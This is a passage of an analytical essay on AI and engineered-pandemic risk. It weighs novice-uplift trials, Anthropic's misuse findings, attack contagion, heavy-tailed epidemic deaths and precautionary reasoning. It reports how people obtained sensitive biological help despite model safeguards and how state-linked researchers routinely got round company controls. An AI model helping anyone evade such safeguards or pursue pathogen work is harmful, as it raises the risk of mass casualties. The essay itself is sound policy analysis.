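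Suppose one person in a million wants to cause an epidemic and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, we would expect about 0.8 of the world's 8 billion people to have both. The real overlap could be smaller if years of scientific training tend to give people careers and colleagues they don't want to lose. It could also be larger, because someone who badly wants to cause an epidemic might study for it.

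The reply is that AI could increase the number of people with both traits without changing anyone's motives. If it raised the share of people with enough skill from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, that number would rise to eight. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises this concern when he warns about what a powerful AI would give to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". RAND's researchers add that AI might also lower the motivational barrier, which would increase both attempts and their success.

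The rarity of past attacks doesn't refute this reply. Attacks may have been rare because few people had the skill, in which case the record stops being a good guide once skill becomes easier to get. The record is much more reassuring if hardly anyone wants to commit an attack. Both explanations fit the past equally well, so a better test is how much AI helps a person who lacks the skill.

### The laboratory trial

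Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that test in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

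Each participant worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

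About 94% of participants across both groups failed, even though they had free equipment, hourly pay, unlimited attempts and no fear of the police. Nothing dissuaded them from trying, so their failure reflects incapacity. Still, about one novice in fifteen finished the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet, so lack of experience is a strong barrier but not a complete one.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Given their model and data, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so the effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The 
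probability that AI helped at all is about 85%.

Some of the detailed results support this. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. By Olvera's arithmetic, a little help with every step raises the overall odds fastest. However, the trial did not show such an effect, and the same model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for finishing all three core tasks.

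"No significant difference" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result makes an enormous benefit from these models unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed one large enough to matter.

### Would a real attacker do better or worse?

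In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Olvera points out that the virus was simpler than influenza and that nobody had to work out how to use it as a weapon.

In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt would be. A determined attacker could keep going for longer than eight weeks, and might put more effort into getting good answers than the participants did. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model. An attacker today would also have better models. Participants got the last new model on 18 August 2025, four days before the work ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

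AI may have helped so little because the obstacle is manual skill, which people learn by doing. If so, better chatbots might not remove it for a long time. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The non-profit SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' transcripts and also found frequent bad advice, according to a notice in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

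This second explanation is less comforting because bad advice is friction that nobody chose or controls, and AI companies are working hard to get rid of it for reasons unrelated to weapons.

### Evidence since the trial

AI already makes a large difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two groups were compared. AI models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests the safeguards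 may have added little friction.

The evidence on planning has changed over time. In January 2024, RAND reported that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. By July 2026, Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* was citing controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans with a frontier model. Plans are the easiest part of an attack to improve, though, and a better plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

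Moderately skilled people may gain more from AI than beginners or experts do. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks thinks that AI design tools already let such people do work that once needed specialists, but that making a virus still takes hands-on training. He doesn't find that requirement very reassuring, because tens of thousands of workers have the training. He also expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s, which would make the training less necessary. His account agrees with Righetti's model, in which science graduates gain more from AI than biologists with doctorates do.

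AI companies' own assessments have become less confident too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites an Anthropic risk report, according to which the company's models may significantly help relevant threat actors but cannot yet replace scarce human expertise.

These findings suggest that AI is reducing the friction from not knowing what to do faster than the friction from not being able to do it. A policy that relies on attackers' incapacity therefore increasingly depends on their lack of laboratory skill and on control of materials.

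### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Trials of what people could do cannot show who is trying, and evidence on that question is rare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some, describing five cases in which researchers used the company's Claude models for work that could support either medicine or biological weapons. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins and venoms. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, and several had links to state programmes. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

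Friction worked as intended in one case, where safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models confined a researcher to its weakest ones. The company judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help. In another case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service used by virologists, and the operator returned within days. In the two cases about toxins and venoms, the filters let most of the work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons.

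These cases support RAND's view of capable actors. Obstacles changed how much help the researchers got and from which model, but did not make them give up. The cases provide little evidence about lone individuals, because the researchers were trained scientists who already had laboratories.

These cases are also hard to interpret. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Friction strict enough to stop the few worrying projects would mainly affect the others. Anthropic takes the cases as a sign that state-linked researchers want its models and routinely get round its controls, but says it does not take them as a sign that an attack is imminent. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, was more alarmed.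 The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him calling them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity. Outsiders cannot easily decide between these readings, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

### Would one success inspire others?

So far we have considered only how friction can lower N. A successful attack could raise it if publicity gave other people the idea or persuaded them that such an attack could work.

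The evidence on whether mass shootings lead to more of them is mixed. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Sherry Towers and colleagues, 2015) estimated that each mass killing with firearms in the United States led to at least 0.3 more on average, and that the effect lasted about 13 days. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) looked for the same pattern in American mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and concluded that the clusters were probably random.

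Hijackings may be a better comparison, because they take more planning and often fail. In *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), the sociologist Robert Holden studied American cases from 1968 to 1972 and found that only successful hijackings led to further attempts. If attacks with pathogens follow the same pattern, stopping an attempt prevents imitations as well as the direct harm.

If each successful attack leads on average to m further successes, and m is below one, then one success leads to 1/(1 − m) in total, counting itself. With m at 0.3, the total is about 1.4. For pathogens, m would be the number of attempts that one success inspires multiplied by the share that work. Suppose a publicised epidemic inspired ten attempts and 5% of them succeeded. Then m would be 0.5, and one epidemic would lead to an average total of two, including the first. If AI raised the success rate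 to 10%, m would reach one, and the expected total would grow indefinitely until something else changed. These figures are invented, but they show that lack of ability limits imitation as well as first attempts, and that this limit can weaken suddenly.

There is reason to expect less imitation than with guns, because someone inspired by a shooting may already own a weapon, while someone inspired by an epidemic would face months of difficult work. If Righetti's guesses about persistence are right, most people would give up. The anthrax letters received enormous publicity, but 25 years later they remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

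But the letters killed five people and did not show that a small group could start a pandemic. A catastrophic success would show that it was possible. People who had held back because they thought it impossible would have to raise their estimate of p, so dissuasion would weaken even if the work were no easier than before.

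## Can expected cost guide policy when one event dominates the losses?

Under an expected-cost rule, a government adds each policy's average harm to its price and picks the policy with the lowest total. Becker's model works this way, and so did the choice between fraud measures. When losses are small and frequent, anyone can soon check the average against the accounts. An average is much harder to interpret when it comes almost entirely from an event nobody has seen.

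### Two policies with the same average

Suppose a steady policy leads to exactly 10,000 deaths every year, while a gamble usually leads to none but carries a 0.1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Both cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $100 billion of expected harm at $10 million a life, so a government that follows an expected-cost rule has no reason to prefer either.

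Over 30 years, the steady policy causes 300,000 deaths. The gamble also averages 300,000 deaths, but it has a 97% chance of causing none and a 3% chance of causing at least 10 million.

An analyst could correct the average for some of what it misses. Ten million deaths in a short time would overwhelm hospitals and shut down much of the economy, so more people would die of other causes than if the same 10 million had died over a thousand years. The analyst can count those extra deaths simply by using a larger figure for the harm of an epidemic.

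But a society might think one enormous disaster worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. If it measured the harm of each disaster as the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.1, the gamble would be twice as bad as the steady policy. A fixed value per life rules this preference out. Other people might prefer the gamble because it will probably kill no one, whereas some deaths are certain under the steady policy, and arithmetic cannot settle which preference is right.

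The gamble's risk is also very hard to estimate, because quiet years, those without a catastrophe, are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a government starts out thinking the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The gamble causes 10,000 expected deaths a year at the lower figure and 100,000 at the higher one, but the government would need about 325 quiet years to become 95% confident in the lower figure. One year of death records would be enough to estimate the toll of the steady policy.

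This rewards officials for neglecting prevention. An official whose cut to a prevention budget raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 1% would still have a 95% chance of getting through a five-year term without one, and would look thrifty.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They model catastrophic losses as insurers do, with events arriving at some rate and each causing a loss of random size, and note that nobody can describe those sizes without some idea of what could go wrong. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of underwriters assign probabilities and costs to them. Under a federal programme, American insurers already estimate what they would lose in hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter and his co-authors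 expect the exercise to curb panic as well as complacency, since a frightening story may look less likely once someone has to fill in the details.

### Are pandemic deaths heavy-tailed?

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events make up most of the total. Deaths from falling off ladders are not heavy-tailed, because one fall doesn't cause others and no single accident can change the yearly figure much. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) provides the main evidence that epidemic deaths are. It covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median toll is 76,000, but the mean is 4.9 million. Four of the 72 (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 flu and HIV/AIDS) account for about 82% of the deaths.

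Cirillo and Taleb argue that the death tolls of the largest epidemics follow a power law, in which the chance of a toll above x is proportional to x^(−α). They estimate α at about 0.6. With that value, a toll above 10x is about a quarter as likely as a toll above x, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the step before. If death tolls had no upper limit, the average would be infinite.

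No epidemic can kill more people than are alive. When Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into the calculation, the mean death toll becomes about 7 million, roughly 40% more than the simple average. They still don't want governments to base policy on averages, and prefer the approach of Dutch flood defence, where engineers use the statistics of the highest seas to decide how high to build the dykes.

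Death tolls from antiquity are rough. To test whether this mattered, the two researchers randomly altered every figure by up to 20% and separately dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. The pattern held across thousands of repetitions. These checks can't correct for a bias throughout the record, such as chroniclers leaving out small epidemics. Tolls can also change quickly. The paper, from April 2020, lists COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths, but the later confirmed count of about 7 million would put it among the ten deadliest epidemics on the list.

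In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral disputes that the average is infinite. He fitted the same data with a log-normal curve like Righetti's, which has a finite mean. When he simulated 72 epidemics from this curve, the results looked almost exactly like the real data on Cirillo and Taleb's tests. A power law describes the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths well enough, but the log-normal fits significantly better when smaller epidemics are included.

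Corral is right that 72 data points cannot establish an infinite mean, but the average from his own curve is hardly usable. His parameters imply a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that comes from epidemics with tolls larger than the world's current population. Capping tolls at that population lowers the mean to about 14 million, which is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure. Corral's curve is less extreme than theirs but gives a larger average, and the two differ mainly over epidemics worse than any on record.

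All 72 epidemics were natural, and a deliberate one could be more or less deadly. Modern medicine has made plague far less deadly than it was in the fourteenth century, but an attacker might choose a pathogen for the harm it would do. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb allows people to set the general statistics aside if they have a real reason to think that "this one is different". Nobody has seen a deliberate epidemic, so there is no way yet to show that one would be different.

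### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman challenged the use of expected cost by arguing that the average loss from some risks can grow without limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. His example was climate change, but he quotes the judge Richard Posner, who lists bioterrorism among the disasters whose probability nobody knows.

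Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and writes C for consumption in the distant future, net of all damage. He works out how much a society would give up now to guarantee itself one extra unit later. The extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, it is worth four times as much if consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much if consumption has fallen to 1% of today's level. A one-in-10,000 chance of that collapse therefore adds as much to the extra unit's average value as the certainty of consumption staying at today's level.

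Next, he assumes that the growth of consumption (the logarithm of C) follows a bell curve. If people know the curve's width, the chance of a collapse shrinks faster than the value of the extra unit grows, and the average stays finite. In practice, people have to estimate the width from limited observations, and the true width might be much greater than they suggest. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with fatter tails, known as Student's t. The chance of a collapse then shrinks too slowly, and the average becomes infinite. More data never completely solves the problem, because almost all of it comes from ordinary outcomes.

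Because an infinite answer is useless, Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall. The more a society values its own survival, the lower he sets the floor. Under his theorem, for any finite amount of data, the average weight on an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as that value rises. Lowering the floor from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% raises the largest possible weight from 10,000 to a million. The result can therefore depend on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

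The argument holds only if limited evidence cannot remove the uncertainty, losses have no firm limit, and people's aversion to risk doesn't fade as they approach destitution. Weitzman accepts that good prior knowledge of the largest possible loss would remove the problem. A payments company has that knowledge, since it can work out the most that a stolen card could cost.

The world's population limits deaths in a pandemic, so with a fixed value per life, the expected loss is finite. But the limit is so high that it barely constrains the estimate. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an epidemic that killed all 8 billion people would add 8,000 expected deaths a year, nearly as many as the steady policy causes. A chance of one in 100,000 would add 80,000, and we could not distinguish between those two probabilities using any historical record.

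### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, thought the dismal theorem depended on special conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gives the example of a planner deciding how close to a geological fault people may build. The planner starts with a once-a-century earthquake, then repeats the analysis with rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance levels off, ordinary analysis works, even if rare earthquakes have a large effect on the answer. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing, no best policy exists. He calls this strong tail dominance, and only this case matches the dismal theorem.

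Strong tail dominance requires an extra unit of consumption to become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. A society that valued consumption this way would pay even if the chance of an impact were one in 10 billion, or far smaller. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

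The tails must also be heavy enough for the degree of risk aversion, η. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the chance of a severe fall in consumption follows a power law with exponent k, and the average is infinite only if η is at least k + 1. He estimated k at about 2.3 to 4.5, using large falls in national output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a separate set of consumption disasters. If k is 3, η must be at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe and twice the value Weitzman used.

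He also noticed that the theorem doesn't include policies. A risk can have an enormous expected loss without justifying any spending if nothing we could buy would reduce it, as might be true of the worst asteroids.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He said that his argument did not depend on his choice of mathematics, and that conventional climate models rested on equally arbitrary assumptions about extreme damage. Nordhaus objected to a utility function because it can produce extreme results, but he used the same function in all his own models. To Weitzman, this showed that Nordhaus's moderate conclusions were fragile too.

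Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity. His evidence that the tails are thin enough is less convincing because it comes mostly from a few decades without a global catastrophe, an example of the Lucretius problem. He does not claim to have resolved the problem of extreme risks, and the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis should apply. Engineered pandemics look like a case of weak tail dominance. Their expected cost is finite, but the estimate stabilizes only once the analyst includes epidemics larger than any on record.

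His point about policy is particularly relevant to friction, which does least to stop states and well-funded groups. If those actors would cause the deadliest epidemics, friction that halved the number of epidemics would cut expected deaths by less than half, because the epidemics it prevented would be milder than average.

### The ordinary case for spending more

Some defenders of cost-benefit analysis think it already requires far more prevention than governments provide. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and early detection. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.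 They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would reduce each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package still easily passes a cost-benefit test, and with the assumptions they consider more reasonable, its benefits are more than 20 times its cost.

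The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement that sceptics can easily doubt. A footnote contains a stronger argument, based on pandemics like COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly chance is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. This argument doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. But much of the pandemic spending is for vaccines and early detection, which also help against natural outbreaks, so the argument supports resilience more directly than friction.

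Shulman and Thornley support spending well above present levels on prevention, but not near-zero tolerance. They reject policies that would impose extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, partly because voters would not accept them.

The same method can put a price on friction. Suppose that new obstacles lower the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 1% to 0.5%, close to what halving the rate would do in Righetti's AI scenario. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the average he takes from natural epidemics, the obstacles save

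0.005 × 2,500,000 = 12,500 expected lives a year.

At $10 million each, those lives are worth $125 billion a year. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that figure.

| Assumption changed | Expected lives saved a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,500 | $125 billion |
| A life is worth $7 million | 12,500 | $88 billion |
| A life is worth $16.5 million | 12,500 | $206 billion |
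| An epidemic kills 7 million on average | 35,000 | $350 billion |
| An epidemic kills 14 million on average | 70,000 | $700 billion |
| Only American lives count | about 500 | about $5 billion |

Economists disagree about the value of a life, but using different values from the official American range changes the answer by a factor of less than three. The average size of an epidemic matters more, and whose lives are counted matters most. The $125 billion figure applies an American value of life to people everywhere, whereas Shulman and Thornley counted only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. The $5 billion in the last row is too low even for a government that considers only American interests, because it leaves out economic damage. If the epidemic cost the country as much as COVID-19 did, the same half-point reduction would be worth $80 billion a year to the United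 States alone. As Shulman and Thornley point out, several countries sharing the cost could justify measures that none of them would fund alone.

### The rule or the numbers?

When expected cost misguides policy, most of the error comes from the inputs. A government will spend too little if it uses the median death toll instead of the mean, ignores deaths abroad, or treats 30 years without a major attack as proof of safety. It can correct these mistakes and still use expected cost.

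The expected-cost rule is partly at fault, at least in its simple form, which multiplies deaths by a fixed price. It treats the steady policy and the gamble as equal by definition, a moral position that people can reasonably reject. It also counts the death of everyone as 8 billion separate losses and adds nothing for the lost possibility of recovery.

Even without those objections, the tail can determine whether expected cost and near-zero tolerance lead to different policies. Suppose a measure costs $50 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.01%. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, the measure saves 2,250 expected lives a year, worth $22.5 billion at $10 million per life, and a government following expected cost should reject it. If the average is 14 million, the benefit is $126 billion and the government should adopt it. The history of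 epidemics does not rule out either average.

Nordhaus's earthquake planner suggests that in such cases the government can repeat the calculation with larger and rarer epidemics and check whether the decision changes. A measure that is worth its cost when only COVID-sized pandemics are counted is worth buying however likely or severe larger ones are. If the decision depends on epidemics that nobody has observed, a single expected-cost figure looks more precise than it is, and officials who rely on it are in effect choosing how much weight to give the worst case without saying so.

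## Does irreversibility justify near-zero tolerance?

A case for near-zero tolerance that didn't depend on guesses about unobserved epidemics would avoid this problem, and irreversibility seems to offer one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some successful attacks would do harm that nobody could ever undo.
2. Even a small chance of such harm becomes a near-certainty if society runs it often enough.
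3. No benefit elsewhere could make up for the loss.
4. So society must keep the chance as close to zero as it can, even where a cost-benefit analysis would stop earlier.

The argument works only if "irreversible" means the same thing in every step. A reader can easily accept the first step while thinking of individual deaths and the third while thinking of the end of humanity.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

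Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. The argument for near-zero tolerance therefore needs a narrower meaning of irreversibility, and there are three candidates. The first is death. The second is the spread of dangerous knowledge or an AI model's weights (parameters), which nobody can reliably recall once other people have copies. The third is a disaster so bad that civilisation might never recover or humanity might die out.

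The permanence of death is a reason to value lives highly, which a cost-benefit analysis already does. It does not by itself justify near-zero tolerance for attacks that could cause an epidemic with millions of deaths. Road deaths are also permanent, and governments allow driving even though accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide.

The pathogen behind such an epidemic could also be impossible to eradicate. Descendants of the 1918 influenza virus still circulate, as does the coronavirus that caused COVID-19. Other people would also learn from an attack that such attacks can work, and nobody could erase that knowledge.

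Past epidemics give much less support to the idea that civilisation would not recover. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that the 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people, nearly 3% of everyone then alive. American life expectancy fell from about 51 years in 1917 to 39 in 1918, then rose to about 55 in 1919. COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of the world's population. American life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021 and had risen to 78.4 by 2023. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and the population took over a century to recover, but European civilisation survived.

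These comparisons have limits. Life expectancy reflects the death rates of a single year, so it rebounds once those rates return to normal, even while families are still grieving. Any historical record would show humanity surviving its epidemics, because nobody would be left to record one that ended it. Natural epidemics are also an uncertain guide to engineered ones, which may help explain why superforecasters and biorisk experts disagreed so widely about the chance of extinction.

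An engineered epidemic on the scale of the 1918 flu would be irreversible for its victims. The release itself might also be irreversible, because nobody could take the pathogen back, but civilisation would probably recover.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make the best-known case for treating some losses as a class apart. They call a loss "ruin" if no recovery is possible, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and has to leave the table. As with repeated attacks, small chances add up. The chance of surviving n independent exposures, each with a chance p of causing ruin, is

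(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in 10,000, an example they use, survival becomes less likely as follows.

| Number of exposures | Chance of avoiding ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 7,000 | 50% |
| 46,000 | 1% |

People who accept one risk of total ruin because it is small have the same reason to accept the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of this kind "as if it were inevitable".

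How alarming this is depends on what counts as an exposure. If society runs the risk once a year, ruin becomes 99% likely only after 46,000 years. But if 100 independent activities each carry the same risk every year, the chance of ruin passes 50% within 70 years. The calculation is a good reason to add up small risks before approving any of them, but it doesn't show that each one is intolerable.

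The formula also assumes that p never changes. Suppose the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and halves every ten years. The chance of surviving forever is then about 86%, because later risks shrink fast enough that their total stays small. If the yearly chance stopped falling at 0.1%, ruin would eventually be almost certain. A society that wants to last has to keep lowering the risk, but it can tolerate some risk for a while.

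Most engineered epidemics would not cause ruin. In Righetti's AI scenario, the chance of at least one epidemic within 30 years is about 27%. If one such epidemic in 1,000 ended civilisation permanently, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance of ruin over the same 30 years would be about 0.03%. After a non-ruinous epidemic, survivors could also change their policies to make the next one less likely, but the formula treats every exposure as identical.

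Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for systemic harm that could bring total, irreversible ruin, such as extinction. They warn that people often mistake local harm for ruin. They exclude small amounts of nuclear power because the damage from an accident stays local, but include genetically modified crops because the crops can spread uncontrollably. A contagious pathogen would also meet that test. But the test may be too easy to meet, because the fact that something can spread doesn't establish that it could ruin everyone. In 2016, the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

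The principle also fits deliberate attacks poorly, because it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky action, and an attacker does not ask for permission. It can restrain only people who act openly, such as a laboratory that wants to create a dangerous pathogen or a company that wants to release a model. Taleb and colleagues also distrust new interventions, which can create new dangers, and prefer to remove the source of a threat. Their argument supports not making a dangerous thing more than it supports building a large surveillance system around it.

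### Can anything compensate?

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so permanent ruin counts as infinite harm. Multiplying infinity by any chance above zero still gives infinity, which no finite benefit could outweigh.

A 1% chance of infinite harm and a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite harm have the same expected cost, so the calculation can't support near-zero tolerance, which requires preferring the smaller chance. A defender could repair the argument by ranking policies by their chance of ruin and considering other costs only to break ties. But a government that followed this rule would impoverish its citizens to make a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin slightly smaller.

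Kaivanto (2025) points out in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that strong forms of precaution violate the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of decision theory. Suppose someone would rather live in a world with a new medicine than without it, and would prefer either world to extinction. Under the axiom, some chance of extinction is small enough for that person to accept in return for the medicine. Strong forms of precaution rule this out because they treat survival as a "protected value" that nobody may trade against anything else.

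The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weaker form of the precautionary principle. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The words "cost-effective" leave room for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At the other extreme, a 2002 version quoted by Kaivanto would block an activity until scientists show that the damage "will not occur". Read literally, it demands complete certainty, a stricter standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

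The claim that nothing compensates for a loss also has a more moderate reading. Sunstein suggests that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from what we might gain in exchange, even if what we lose isn't infinitely valuable. Parents would say that no sum could replace their child, but they still drive the child to school. It can be reasonable to run a small risk of a loss that nothing would make up for. Sunstein says that this way of thinking about irreversibility doesn't point to any particular policy.

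Even if the harm is finite, a very small probability of it can outweigh every other consideration when the lost future is valued highly enough. An activist can claim that a new vaccine has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity, the manufacturer can claim the same about banning it, and neither can prove the other wrong. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years. They add that some hypothetical dangers, such as the Loch Ness monster, would threaten only people nearby.

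This rules out many silly examples but not engineered pathogens, which have no long record of harmlessness and can spread. To take them seriously while ignoring the activist's vaccine, one has to judge that they are the more likely danger. That brings probability back into the argument, and somebody has to decide how unlikely a danger must be before it can be ignored.

### When precaution points both ways

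Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), he argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. Strict limits on research with dangerous viruses might prevent an attack, but they might also delay a vaccine. People would then die in a natural outbreak that the vaccine would have stopped, and their deaths would be just as irreversible as deaths from an attack.

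Taleb and colleagues answer a version of this objection, which is that precaution about ruin would stop people from even crossing the road. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but his mistake doesn't kill everyone else, so such precaution needn't stop people from taking ordinary risks.

The reply works only when one choice could lead to ruin and the other could not. If an engineered pathogen could end civilisation and a natural one almost certainly could not, the danger of ruin can decide the vaccine example. For smaller disasters, both choices could lead to millions of deaths, so a government has to compare how likely those deaths are and how much each policy would change the odds.

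Fear can make that comparison harder. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an unpleasant electric shock. The median answer was $7 if the chance of the shock was 1%, and only $10 if it was 99%. To avoid losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18. Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to react to a vivid, frightening outcome and hardly notice how likely it is. A government whose voters think this way might spend almost as much on an unlikely threat as on a likely one.

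Taleb and colleagues think such experiments are misleading because they leave out the consequences, which people tend to underestimate. A strong reaction to a small probability can be sensible if the harm is large enough. That is a fair defence of worrying about pandemics, but it doesn't explain the shock experiment, where the harm stayed the same and making it 99 times as likely raised the price by less than half.

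Sunstein nevertheless supports extra precautions against the worst cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities, which economists call uncertainty rather than risk. Only uncertainty could justify a rule other than expected cost, because the first two reasons correct mistakes in applying that rule, and a government that had already corrected them would have no reason to add a further margin.

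### Choosing by the worst case

One such rule is maximin, under which a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions he takes from John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes under consideration must be realistic, which is meant to exclude the activist's vaccine.

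Engineered pandemics meet these conditions only in part. Few people would call millions of deaths acceptable. Probability estimates are poor, but forecasters can give ranges, as Righetti does. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because the research and AI tools that might help an attacker also help doctors, and people care a lot about cures. No policy guarantees a safe minimum either, since natural pandemics would continue.

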